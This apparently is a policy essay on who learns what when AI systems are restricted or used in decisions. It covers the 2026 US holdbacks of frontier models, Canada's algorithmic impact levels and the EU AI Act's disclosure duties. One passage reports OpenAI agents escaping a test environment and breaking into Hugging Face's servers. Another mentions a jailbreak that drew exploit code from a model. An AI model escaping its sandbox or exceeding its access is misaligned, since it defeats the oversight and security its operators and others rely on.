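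The electronic boundary is a better model than a general veto. It lets an emergency official order every driverless car out of a street for as long as the danger lasts, without proving that the cars are unsafe in general. If a construction crew could directly close its stretch of freeway to driverless cars in the same way, its safety would depend less on whether Waymo's latest software recognises traffic cones.

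## Who was told when frontier models were held back in 2026

When a company wants to release a frontier model, nobody outside government and industry can read an application and object before the decision. The developer applies its own safety framework, and since June 2026 the US government has also reviewed some models before release, under rules it refuses to publish. San Francisco had more opportunity to object to driverless taxis in 2023, when it could read Waymo's application and respond before the vote, although it lost.

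When a company or the government holds a model back, customers lose a product, but people who have never used the model also have something at stake. For example, a patient whose hospital runs old software is safer if criminals get a model that is good at hacking later, and safer still if the hospital's technicians get it first.

| 2026 | Event | Who knew before the public | What the public learned |
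|---|---|---|---|
| April 7 | Anthropic limits Claude Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations | Those partners and US officials | The model's hacking ability, with examples |
| June 12 | A government order takes Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline | Amazon researchers, the government, then Anthropic | "National security", plus Anthropic's account |
| June 26 | OpenAI limits GPT-5.6 to selected partners | US officials, about a month ahead | The government had asked for the limit |
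| August 4 | The White House shows companies its review framework | The companies it invited | That the framework exists, plus some leaks |
| November 30 | Anthropic pauses general release of new frontier models | Anthropic | Its misuse filters need improvement |
| December 5 | Anthropic and OpenAI announce weaknesses in cryptography | The US government | The general problem, but no algorithm |

### What the companies decide for themselves

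A safety framework sets capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability, and the safeguards a company needs once a model reaches each threshold. Under the April 2025 edition of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model rated "High" in an area such as cybersecurity needs adequate safeguards before release, and a model rated "Critical" also needs them during development. An internal advisory group examines the evidence and makes a recommendation, OpenAI's leaders decide, and a board committee oversees them.

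The public usually learns the result from a system card on the day of release, when it is too late to object. A company can also rewrite its framework, as Anthropic did in February 2026 when it dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, cited that decision in November when it organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company".

Later that month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved. It had also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. The public therefore heard the decision and the general reason from the person responsible, but cannot judge how weak the filters were or when they will be good enough.

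### The order of June 12

President Trump created the government's review on June 2 through *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026), which directs officials to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses the test to decide whether a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before any other outside partner, and the developer and the government together choose which "trusted partners" get the model early. Participation is voluntary, and the order expressly does not authorise a licensing requirement. Officials may share their assessments with developers and researchers, but this part of the order does not require them to tell the public anything.

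Ten days later, on June 12, the government used a different power. The Commerce Department applied export controls, which restrict foreigners' access to sensitive technology, to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public on June 9, and Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of security partners. The directive arrived at 5:21 p.m. and covered every foreign national, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The company couldn't check its customers' nationality, so it cut off everyone. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), from a nonprofit that is suing for the government's records, says Anthropic had ninety minutes to comply and that no one had ever used this authority to control access to an AI model.

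Anthropic told the public about the directive that evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). According to the statement, the government's letter gave no details of its concern, and officials had supplied only verbal evidence of a possible "jailbreak", a way around the model's safeguards. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official had confirmed to reporters that the Commerce Department sent the letter. But the government had not published the order when Just Security examined it in *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive*.

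Most of what the public knows about the reasons therefore comes from Anthropic, the company that the order hurt. Its June 12 statement described a few minor, previously known software flaws. On June 30, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) added that the jailbreak came from Amazon researchers, and that in one case the model had written code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic said every other model it tested could write the same code, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5. If that is right, the government withdrew a product over an ability that people could easily get elsewhere. But the government may have had other evidence, and readers have no statement from it to compare with Anthropic's.

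Some US organisations got Mythos 5 back on June 26. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and the public regained Fable 5 the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that it said blocked the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote on X that officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests, as Bove (2026) reported in Fortune. A hospital that had lost access for over two weeks could not learn from his post what the danger had been or whether it had passed.

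### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished rules

OpenAI had been previewing GPT-5.6 with the government for about a month when two White House offices asked it to limit the launch. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before release. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff in a memo that officials would approve access one customer at a time, according to The Decoder.

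On June 26 OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners and gave the government their names. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* attributed the limit to the government's request and argued that such a process should not become the long-term default. OpenAI's own framework had not ruled out a wider release. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, the model found flaws and some building blocks of an attack but did not produce a complete working attack on its own, so OpenAI rated it below "Critical". Axios linked the request to a review process the government was still designing. The public did not learn of any particular danger in GPT-5.6 that would explain the delay.

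In the same month, officials told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's testing unit, to stop publishing its model reviews while the government put the June order into practice, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised by Gizmodo.

The White House finished its review framework at the start of August. An unnamed official told Axios it was unclassified but said "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies saw a draft at a meeting on August 4, according to Fortune (2026). Leaks to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) suggest that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define "state of the art". It leaves out open models, which anyone can download and run. Semafor reported that some in the industry worried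 that companies the White House had not briefed might stay out because they knew too little about the framework. The secrecy could therefore leave the government with fewer models to review.

Protect Democracy asked for the records in August and sued on September 1. The government handed over 132 pages that month, which Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, described as revealing the framework only "very partly". The administration then declined to produce the key documents despite an agreement in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. It did have to list what it was withholding. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the list:

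| Withheld record | Pages | Date |
|---|---|---|
| The voluntary framework | 7 | July 31 |
| A draft executive order, including discussion of legal authority | 7 | May 24 |
| 28 emails and letters telling AI companies which trusted partners could have early access | 46 | June 25 to September 17 |

The government is withholding the framework partly under the national security exemption, which protects only classified information. Officials may have classified the document after August, or the unnamed official may have been wrong. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the government's reasons in the documents it reviewed.

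Critics think the review is voluntary in name only. Lawfare's October analysis and the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* both called it a "de facto" licensing system. That description seems fair for companies that saw what happened to Anthropic in June. An ordinary licensing system, though, has published rules and a way to appeal. The EU, for instance, sets out its powers to restrict a model's access to the market in published legislation.

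On September 29 companies made further voluntary commitments in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. Reuters reported on December 3 that six of them (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until January 31, 2027, so the auditors may begin work before they know what to check.

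### Telling the people who can fix it

Computer security has a long-established way to share dangerous information in stages, called coordinated disclosure. Someone who finds a software flaw tells the program's maintainer privately, to protect users from attackers until a fix is available. The finder also sets a deadline, often 90 days, to discourage the maintainer from ignoring the problem. The maintainer writes a fix, users install it, and the finder publishes the details. If the maintainer does nothing, the finder normally publishes once the deadline passes.

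Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) applied this practice to a whole model, Mythos Preview, which had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave the model to 11 named partners, such as Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. Many of the partners had been using it for weeks before the public knew. Anthropic also discussed the model's abilities with US officials and promised a public report within 90 days.

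The public could read about flaws that maintainers had already fixed, including one that had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. For many unfixed flaws, Anthropic published only a "hash", a short code computed from the full description. Nobody can work out the flaw from the hash, but once Anthropic publishes the description, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the company hasn't altered the description.

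By June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced access for about 150 more organisations. Since October, security professionals have been able to apply for one of three levels of access.

Glasswing shares information according to what people can do with it, whereas a graded duty of disclosure depends on what they have at stake. A patient may have a lot at stake when her hospital's software has an unfixed flaw, but she can't fix it, and publishing it would also inform thieves, so it is right to tell the maintainer first. She still depends on her hospital being among those that get help early. The June order directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain security tools, including covered models where appropriate, but the government keeps its list of trusted partners secret, so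 she can't find out whether her hospital is on it.

### A flaw with no maintainer

On December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the mathematics that protects the internet. The companies said they had promptly told the US government and consulted it on "what to disclose and when". They did not name any algorithm. They said the weaknesses were no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer "post-quantum" standards, which rest on different mathematics.

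The government's statements three days earlier were less clear. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) reports that three federal bodies, including the NSA, said they had found no immediate and widespread threat. On the same day, the NSA alone issued a notice calling the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information. Both can be true if the danger is serious but some way off, but Reuters could not immediately reconcile them, and an ordinary reader would have had even more trouble doing so.

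A maintainer can usually fix a software flaw with an update, but a weakness in widely used mathematics may require thousands of organisations to replace part of their systems, which can take years. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to make their own switch in the first half of 2027, earlier than they had intended. Even naming the algorithm could help attackers during the changeover by showing them and their AI models where to look.

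The outline is useful to banks, which now know to switch sooner, but their customers can do little with it except install updates and wait. People who own bitcoin are worse off. The signatures that prove who may spend a bitcoin depend on mathematics called elliptic curves, and the joint statement doesn't mention whether the weaknesses affect it. Owners have to decide whether to sell without knowing this.

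The announcement also sets no deadline for disclosure, which coordinated disclosure needs to be trustworthy. The companies will not publish their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries, so outsiders can't tell how long the government knew before it warned anyone. The companies could publish the dates now and commit to publishing the technical details once an independent cryptographer judges that critical systems have switched.

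### How much secrecy the danger justifies

The June order classified the government's test for a good reason, since a developer that knew the test could train a model to score just below the threshold. A list of trusted partners would show thieves where to steal access to a dangerous model. Confidentiality may also make companies more candid, as it may with California's incident reports. The government says it identified the trusted partners from confidential customer lists that companies had submitted for national security purposes.

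Protect Democracy argues that when the rules are secret, Congress can't supervise the review, courts can't examine it, companies that the government excludes can't find out why, and the public can't check whether officials are favouring their friends. The complaint also cites a case in which openness worked. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, the model-hosting company. About six weeks later, OpenAI published a 37-page technical report, and two independent groups, METR and Redwood Research, published their own analysis based on about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work. OpenAI chose to cooperate and the disclosure came after the event, so the case is weaker evidence about what officials can safely reveal during a live review.

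The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Protect Democracy doesn't ask for the classified test or its thresholds. Tech Policy Press also accepts that some technical detail should stay secret, and suggests a public measure of computing power or ability so that developers know whether to expect a review. The remaining dispute is mainly about whether to publish the text of the framework, the names of the companies taking part and the way officials choose who gets access. The case for hiding the text is weak, because a criminal gains nothing from knowing how long a review lasts, who makes the decision or how a company can challenge it. California published its rules for driverless cars while letting companies keep some evidence confidential.

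The government could also issue a short notice whenever it holds back a model, stating the type of danger, whether people need to do anything and when it will review the decision. Even without revealing the jailbreak, such a notice in June would have given the public a second account to compare with Anthropic's.

### Asking the public

AI companies have occasionally asked the public about risk, but the best-documented exercise was not connected to a release. In June 2023 the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, recruited 1,000 Americans who matched the population by age, sex, income and region. Participants saw pairs of statements about making AI safe, picked the one they thought more important, and could add their own. The nonprofit's *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* (2023) reports that participants had written all five of the most popular statements, out of 136. The top one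 was that people should fully understand what AI systems are and how they work.

On average, statements about oversight, understanding and governance ranked above those about any specific risk. The exact ranking means little, because the format favours statements that few people would oppose, such as using AI to help people and not hurt them. But the least popular statement called for getting rid of regulations and letting the technology "run wild", which suggests that participants cared who was in charge. They could have learned something about who was in charge from the framework that the White House withheld three years later.

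OpenAI had agreed to attend a discussion with six participants and to consider and respond to the results. In its published response, the company agreed that overreliance on AI needed better evaluation and listed work it was already doing, but it did not commit to delaying or changing any model. The project had deliberately focused on the design of safety tests, and its report recommended tying future public input to actual decisions. Later that year, Anthropic and the same nonprofit asked about 1,000 Americans to help write principles for a chatbot. Anthropic trained an experimental model on the results. This gave the public more influence than a discussion would, but still no say over a release.

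A thousand members of the public could settle some questions in advance without seeing any secrets, though they couldn't examine a jailbreak in the few hours before an emergency order. For example, they could decide whether rural hospitals should get a new security model before large banks, or how long a company may keep quiet about a flaw that affects everyone. A government that published their answers and explained any departure from them would give the public some influence over the next model it holds back.

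## Canada's scale of notice for government algorithms

Canada publishes the rules its federal departments must follow when software helps them make decisions about people, whereas the White House withheld its rules for reviewing AI models in 2026. The Canadian rules include the formula that sets how much a department must tell the person affected, and they require more disclosure when the decision could have a greater effect on that person. This is the clearest graded duty of disclosure now in force, although each department works out the grade itself.

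The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* covers technology that makes an "administrative decision" or helps an official make one. An administrative decision affects a person's legal rights, privileges or interests, such as whether she gets a benefit or a work permit. Departments must therefore follow the directive even when the software only advises an official, whereas a New York employer can avoid the hiring law by giving a score less weight. The Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that manages the federal administration, launched the directive in 2019 and gave departments until April 2020 to comply.

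### The four levels

Under Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, every system gets a level from I to IV. The government last amended the directive on June 24, 2025. The table follows the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), the consultation draft, so its wording may differ in places from the final text.

| | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
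|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likely impact | Little or none, brief | Moderate, short-term | High, hard to reverse | Very high, irreversible |
| Notice before the decision | Plain-language notice wherever people use the service | As Level I | The same, plus directions to the published explanation | As Level III |
| Explanation | General account of the system on a website | The same, plus individual reasons for a refusal or regulatory action | As Level II | As Level II |
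| Peer review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
| Human involvement | Software may decide; staff check quality and can override it | As Level I | A person makes the final decision | As Level III |
| Publication | The impact assessment | The same, plus the peer review or a summary | As Level II | As Level II |
| Who approves use | Assistant deputy minister | Assistant deputy minister | Deputy head of the department | Treasury Board |

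Before the 2025 amendments, departments owed people no notice of a Level I system. The draft extended notice to all four levels.

These rules serve someone well if a department refuses her a benefit with the help of Level II software. The department must tell her about the software through every channel it uses for the service, so if she applies by telephone, she should hear about it by telephone. With the refusal, she gets the main factors behind the software's output, an explanation of how officials used it, and her options for challenging the decision. Kistler, the job applicant who sued Eightfold, wanted much the same information from that company.

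The duty to give individual reasons applies only when a decision denies someone a benefit or service, or involves a regulatory action. A claimant whose application the software ranks last hasn't been refused anything, so she may wait months without an explanation.

### From answers to a level

A department determines a system's level with the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, an online questionnaire that it completes early in design and again before the system goes live. The current version, described in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points. Another 41 questions, worth up to 77 points, cover how the department manages the risk.

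The department adds up its risk points to get the raw score. If it earns at least 80 percent of the mitigation points, it deducts 15 percent from the raw score. It then divides the result by 169 and expresses it as a percentage. Level I covers scores up to 25 percent, Level II 26 to 50, Level III 51 to 75, and Level IV 76 and above.

Suppose a department builds a tool that screens applications for a disability benefit, and its raw score is 88:

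1. 88 ÷ 169 is 52 percent, which is just inside Level III.
2. The department earns 62 of the 77 mitigation points, or 80.5 percent, so it qualifies for the deduction.
3. 88 × 0.85 is 74.8, and 74.8 ÷ 169 is 44 percent. The tool is now at Level II.

With 61 mitigation points, or 79 percent, the tool would have stayed at Level III. Mitigation points are counted before the level is set, and they can lower it. The Secretariat states that the measures required at each level don't change the level once they are in place, but departments take those measures after the level is set.

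For the applicant, the drop from Level III to Level II changes what happens to her application more than what she is told. She still gets a notice, and reasons if the department refuses her. But the notice no longer has to direct her to the published explanation, and the software may now refuse her without a person making the final decision. A drop at the bottom of the scale costs her more information. The same arithmetic gives these ranges:

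| Raw score | Level before deduction | Level after deduction | What no longer applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 44 to 49 | II | I | Individual reasons for a refusal; peer review |
| 87 to 99 | III | II | A human final decision; directions to the explanation; approval by the deputy head |
| 129 to 149 | IV | III | The second expert; approval by the Treasury Board |

Rewarding safeguards makes some sense, because a well-tested system should make fewer mistakes. But people need to know the reasons for a decision to challenge the mistakes that remain, and good testing doesn't provide those reasons. It would make more sense to base notice and explanation on the raw score and let mitigation reduce only the internal approvals.

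The points also measure more than the effect on people. Questions about data are worth up to 55 points, slightly more than the 52 for impact. A system with the maximum points for impact and type of decision, and none for anything else, would score 60, or 36 percent, which would place it in Level II. No real system would score like that, but a simple program using tidy data can do as much damage to a person's life as a complicated one, and it will usually get a lower grade.

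Departments must also choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know an answer. This is sensible for mitigation questions, since a department shouldn't get credit for a safeguard it can't confirm. But on risk questions, a department that hasn't looked into a danger gets a lower risk score than one that has looked and found it.

Consultation is now worth 10 of the 77 mitigation points in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, up from 2 of 46 in an earlier edition. The new questions also cover when the consultation took place and what the department will do with the answers. But a department needs only 62 points for the deduction, and the other mitigation questions are worth 67, so in principle it can qualify without consulting anyone.

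### Departments grading their own systems

One published assessment covers software that helps clear a backlog of pay problems among federal employees, many caused by the failed Phoenix payroll system. The software looks up the relevant rules and advises the staff who settle each case, starting with cases more than a year old. Public Services and Procurement Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA)* gave the project a raw score of 54 out of 126 under the older questionnaire. The project's 38 mitigation points, one more than it needed for a reduction, lowered the score to 46, which was still Level II.

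The department answered some questions frankly, giving itself three points for working under intense public scrutiny and three more because the people affected were particularly vulnerable. But it rated the effect on people's economic interests as "little to no impact", although the software helps determine their pay, and it explained that rating in terms of efficiency. Asked about health and well-being, it described less tedious work for the pay staff and didn't mention the employees waiting for their money.

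Those answers probably made no difference to the level, because three more points for economic interests would still have left the project at Level II. The pay staff also make every decision and can correct errors. The case is better evidence that a department can overlook the affected person than that it will cheat to get a lower level.

A low grade mattered more for a tool used in Employment Insurance, the federal unemployment benefit. The tool picks out claims where a recalculation would not change the payment, so that officers can deal with the others first. In its assessment on the Government of Canada website, the employment department scored the tool 30 and placed it in Level I, which at the time required no notice and no peer review. If the department used the 126-point questionnaire, as seems likely, three more points would have put the tool in Level II.

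The department makes random manual checks of the tool's results. But if the software wrongly predicts that a claim won't change, the claimant may wait longer for money she is owed, and nobody had to tell her that software was involved. A similar tool for the same benefit scored only 27, yet the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* placed it in Level II, probably because an earlier version of the Secretariat's questionnaire had a lower maximum score. Two groups of claimants in much the same position were therefore owed different notice.

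### Does publication catch a low grade?

One argument for self-grading is that each department knows its own system best, and a central office could not properly study hundreds of them. A named official is responsible for the assessment, and the department must publish it, so anyone can object to an implausible answer.

Because the assessments are published, anyone can read the odd answers about the pay software. The World Privacy Forum, a nonprofit research group, interviewed an immigration and refugee lawyer who uses the assessments to understand the software that influences his clients' cases, according to an article reposted by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. A lawyer like him sees many similar cases and can raise what he finds in an appeal. Few people claiming Employment Insurance have a lawyer who can do this.

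As with system cards, readers can question the reasoning but have to take most of the facts on trust. The only assessment departments must publish is the final one, which comes shortly before the system goes live, so critics see it when changes are already expensive.

Peer reviewers are in a better position, because they can examine the system itself. The 2024 draft also included the impact assessment in their review. But the department chooses its own reviewers, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*, and they may include a contractor it pays. More seriously, peer review starts at Level II, so a department that wrongly rates itself Level I also avoids the review that could have found the mistake.

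The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat seems to know that its own checks have been weak. Its *4th Review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making Consultation Survey Questions* listed a goal to "increase and verify departmental compliance", and proposed that each department report that it complied. A department that wrongly believed its system was harmless would presumably still report that it complied. The Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) also proposed that a senior official approve each assessment before publication. This would give the official a reason to read the assessment carefully, though the same official may also want the system running.

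The June 2025 amendments strengthened senior officials' accountability and the rules on testing and monitoring, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*. On the same day, the questionnaire gained more detailed questions about algorithms and impacts. Longer answers give critics more to examine, although the same people still write them.

Two changes would deal with most of the problem. The Secretariat could pick a few Level I assessments at random each year and have an outside expert score them again. It could also set a minimum, so that any system that helps refuse, reduce or delay a benefit starts at Level II regardless of its score. The EU AI Act similarly ties many duties to what a system is used for. With a minimum, a claimant's right to an explanation would no longer depend on three points, but there would be less room for judgement, and some harmless tools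 would need an extra notice and review.

### The list of 409 systems

Canada had no official list of the AI systems its departments use until November 2025, when the government published a register of more than 400 systems from 42 institutions (Government of Canada, *Canada launches first register of AI uses in federal government*, 2025). Before then, Joanna Redden, a professor at Western University, had pieced together her own database, which showed hundreds of uses of AI in the federal government, Global News reported.

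The government assembled the register from existing material, including impact assessments, answers to questions in Parliament and responses to freedom of information requests. The published assessments therefore can't have covered all federal AI, but many systems on the register wouldn't need an assessment. A program that drafts emails for civil servants, for example, makes no decision about anyone. The share of registered systems with a published assessment is therefore a poor measure of compliance. A better measure would count only the systems that make or support decisions about people, but these aren't easy to identify from the register.

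Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026), in *Bureaucratic Silences*, analysed all 409 entries. They point out that most of Canada's more than 200 federal departments and agencies do not appear. About 39 percent of the systems were in use and 44 percent in development. Roughly a fifth used personal information, and almost a quarter of the entries did not specify data practices.

They also found that 86 percent of the systems were for internal use, but software that only officials use can still affect the public. The border agency's SSAName3, for example, flags travellers and goods as high-risk and draws on 28 banks of personal data, more than any other system on the register. A traveller whom it confuses with somebody else may well miss her flight, even though she never sees the software.

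The register would not help her much. The fields Das and colleagues describe include the vendor, data sources and intended results, but not an impact level, an error rate or a way to complain. Many entries list no risks or limitations. The entry for software that checks identity documents describes it as working "when certain criteria are met" but doesn't cover blurred photographs or new kinds of fraud. Few entries describe how staff learn to recognise the software's mistakes. Das and colleagues conclude that such registers risk offering "visibility without contestability".

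The study covered only the register's entries, not the systems themselves, so a department with excellent training may have had nowhere to describe it. The government called the register a first version for gathering feedback and consulted the public through an online form from January to March 2026. A second version is due by the end of the year, and in June the Government of Canada's *National Action Plan on Open Government Commitment* reported "substantial progress" on that version. The government plans for the register to cover how departments trained each model and what they do about bias and privacy. Adding the system's level, a link to its assessment and the address for an appeal would help an affected person more.

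Many people get nothing from the directive because it doesn't cover the systems that affect them. It leaves out systems that departments developed or bought before April 2020 and systems still in testing. The text in force before June 2025 also excluded seven independent offices that answer to Parliament, including the Auditor General and the Privacy Commissioner, though the 2024 draft removed that exclusion. The directive has never covered provinces, cities or private companies. Since the provinces run most hospitals, schools and welfare programmes, some of the decisions that matter most to Canadians fall outside the scale.

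### Britain's public records

The UK relies more on publication than Canada does. Under its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a public body records what an algorithmic tool does, why the body uses it and who is responsible, and the government publishes the record on its website. Nobody sends it to the people the tool affects. The standard has no equivalent of the Canadian levels, so it doesn't require the body to explain each refusal, even when the tool has grave consequences.

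The British records are useful because a journalist can compare them more easily than letters sent to individuals, but they reach few of the people affected. In September 2026, after ten hearings and more than 70 written submissions, the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights reported in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* that people are often unaware that AI is being used in ways that affect them and their rights. The report lists a lack of transparency among the problems that arise once a system is in use. It also describes the law as "patchy and confused", with gaps that leave some people without redress.

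The committee examined companies as well as public bodies, so this is not a verdict on the recording standard. But one of its examples shows a limit of publishing records online. The committee heard that AI is used to profile prisoners in ways that disproportionately affect Black and Minority Ethnic people. Prisoners generally can't browse the internet, so even a perfect online record would not reach those whose profiles had counted against them.

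The committee wants a new regulator and a dedicated AI law, with bans on the most dangerous uses and rules for others based on their risk. If Parliament agrees, it could keep the public records and add the most useful part of the Canadian scale, the explanation given with a refusal. A prison officer could give the prisoner that explanation on paper.

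## The EU AI Act: what each risk tier owes to the people affected

Unlike Canada's scale, which binds only federal departments, the European Union's AI Act also binds private companies. It grades systems mainly by what people use them for. Its strictest tier is a list of bans. The "high-risk" tier covers AI that keeps regulated products such as medical devices safe, as well as the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, including hiring, education, credit, public benefits, policing and migration. A third tier covers chatbots, synthetic media and a few other systems that people should be able to recognise as AI. The Act leaves alone most other software, such as spam filters.

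Most of the Act's obligations to affected people fall under the high-risk tier. The EU postponed that tier's main duties in July 2026, days before they were due to start.

| Article | Who informs whom | What they say | In December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | Developer → deployer | Instructions for use, including accuracy, known risks and human oversight | Postponed |
| 26(7) | Employer → workers and their representatives | That a high-risk system will be used on them | Postponed |
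| 26(11) | Deployer → people it makes decisions about | That they are subject to a high-risk system | Postponed |
| 27 | Public bodies and some companies → regulator | The likely effect on people's rights | Postponed |
| 49 and 71 | Developers and public bodies → anyone online | An entry in an EU database | In force on paper |
| 50 | Developers and deployers → people exposed | That they are dealing with AI or its output | In force |
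| 53 | Developers of general-purpose models → regulator, business customers, public | Technical documents; for the public, a summary of the training data | In force |
| 55 | Developers of the most powerful models → regulator | Serious incidents | In force |
| 86 | Deployer → affected person who asks | The AI's role and the main elements of the decision | In force on paper |

Article 50 is the only article that clearly gives affected people information today. Developers must make sure people know when they are talking to a chatbot, unless it is obvious, and must put machine-readable marks on synthetic content. Deployers must disclose deepfakes and some AI-written texts on matters of public interest. They must also disclose when they use software that reads people's emotions or sorts them by physical traits. The deadline for informing people is "at the latest at the time of the first interaction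 or exposure", as quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons. Companies don't have to label deepfakes they made before August 2, 2026, according to another law firm, Reed Smith.

These labels might have helped Aisha, a participant in Smith and colleagues' focus group who nearly set out to rescue her parents because of a picture of an invented snowstorm. But the Act doesn't count someone using AI for private purposes as a deployer, so a private individual who posted the picture would have had no duty to label it.

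### What a rejected applicant would learn

Once the postponed duties apply, a European applicant in Kistler's position should be told that software is assessing her. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to inform people that "they are subject to the use of the high-risk AI system". This includes systems that only assist a decision, so an employer can't avoid the duty by giving the score less weight, as it can in New York.

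Article 26(11) doesn't specify anything else the notice must contain. One of the Act's recitals, the explanatory notes at the front, says the notice should include the system's purpose, the type of decision and the right to an explanation (reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya). Recitals help courts interpret a law but create no duties. The article also sets no deadline, so an employer could apparently tell an applicant about a hiring score after rejecting her, whereas a company must identify a chatbot by the first message.

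Employees get earlier notice, because Article 26(7) requires employers to inform them and their representatives before using a high-risk system. RTR, the Austrian regulator, includes recruitment software that screens or filters applications among these systems. A company's works council may therefore hear about the software before any applicant does.

The right to an explanation would give her more. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 86*, she can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. The decision must have a legal or similarly significant effect on her, but she judges whether it has harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights. Canada gives a similar explanation with a refusal, but under Article 86 the applicant has to ask for it. The Austrian Social Ministry (2025) has published a manual that teaches consumers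 how to ask, which suggests the ministry doubts that many would manage alone.

BEUC (2026), the umbrella group for European consumer organisations, wants the Commission's guidelines to make deployers offer explanations without waiting for a request. This seems right at least for refusals, since a rejected applicant may not know there is anything to ask about. BEUC also wants a two-step route in which someone who gets no proper explanation can then file a complaint. This would make more difference if the complaint could change the decision. Under Article 85, anyone can complain to a national authority, but the authority uses the complaint to supervise companies and has no duty to reopen the individual's case.

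It is also unclear whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. The 2026 law did not postpone it, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gives its starting date as August 2, 2026. But the right applies to high-risk systems, and Article 6, which classifies them, doesn't apply until December 2027. An employer could argue that no hiring tool is legally high-risk before then, and the applicant's lawyer could reply that hiring is on the Annex III list, which is already law. The same uncertainty affects the duty to register systems in the database.

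In the meantime, European data protection law gives some applicants a similar right. In February 2025 the EU's highest court ruled that a company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied when it used a person's data to produce a score. That right mainly concerns decisions made without meaningful human involvement. It may not cover the decision of a recruiter who reads the score and then decides for herself, but Article 86 would.

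### Patients, pedestrians and test subjects

Articles 26(11) and 86 apply only to the uses in Annex III. Software like LumineticsCore, the American eye test, would normally be classed as high-risk because it is a medical device, not through Annex III. Under Article 13, the clinic would get instructions for use that include accuracy figures, but the Act wouldn't require the clinic to tell the patient about the software or explain the result. The EU presumably relies on the doctor to do this, as American law mostly does.

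The Act gives pedestrians even less. It leaves cars almost entirely to other EU legislation, so its duties on notice and explanation don't apply to a driverless taxi. The 2026 law did the same for industrial machinery, although the Commission must write matching safety requirements into the machinery rules by August 2028.

People have much stronger rights when a company tests a high-risk system on them before selling it. Outside law enforcement, a company that tests an unfinished hiring tool in real conditions generally needs each participant's informed consent. Participants can withdraw without giving a reason, and the company must be able to reverse or disregard the system's output. These rules follow the tradition of medical research. Once the tool is on sale, an employer can use it on thousands of applicants just by notifying them. Some difference is reasonable, because a finished product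 should have passed its checks, but the stakes for the applicant are the same.

The Act's newest ban, which has applied since December 2, 2026, prohibits AI systems that generate realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without that person's explicit and informed consent. This gives people a right to refuse even though they have usually never used the software. The Act treats this harm as too serious to address with a label. Companies that sell general image generators can comply by building in adequate safeguards. A business or professional who deliberately makes such an image breaks the ban whatever tool they use, but the Act leaves people acting privately to other laws, such as criminal law.

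### Sixteen more months

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) amended the Act and postponed the high-risk duties for the uses in Annex III from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027. The new date for AI in regulated products is August 2, 2028.

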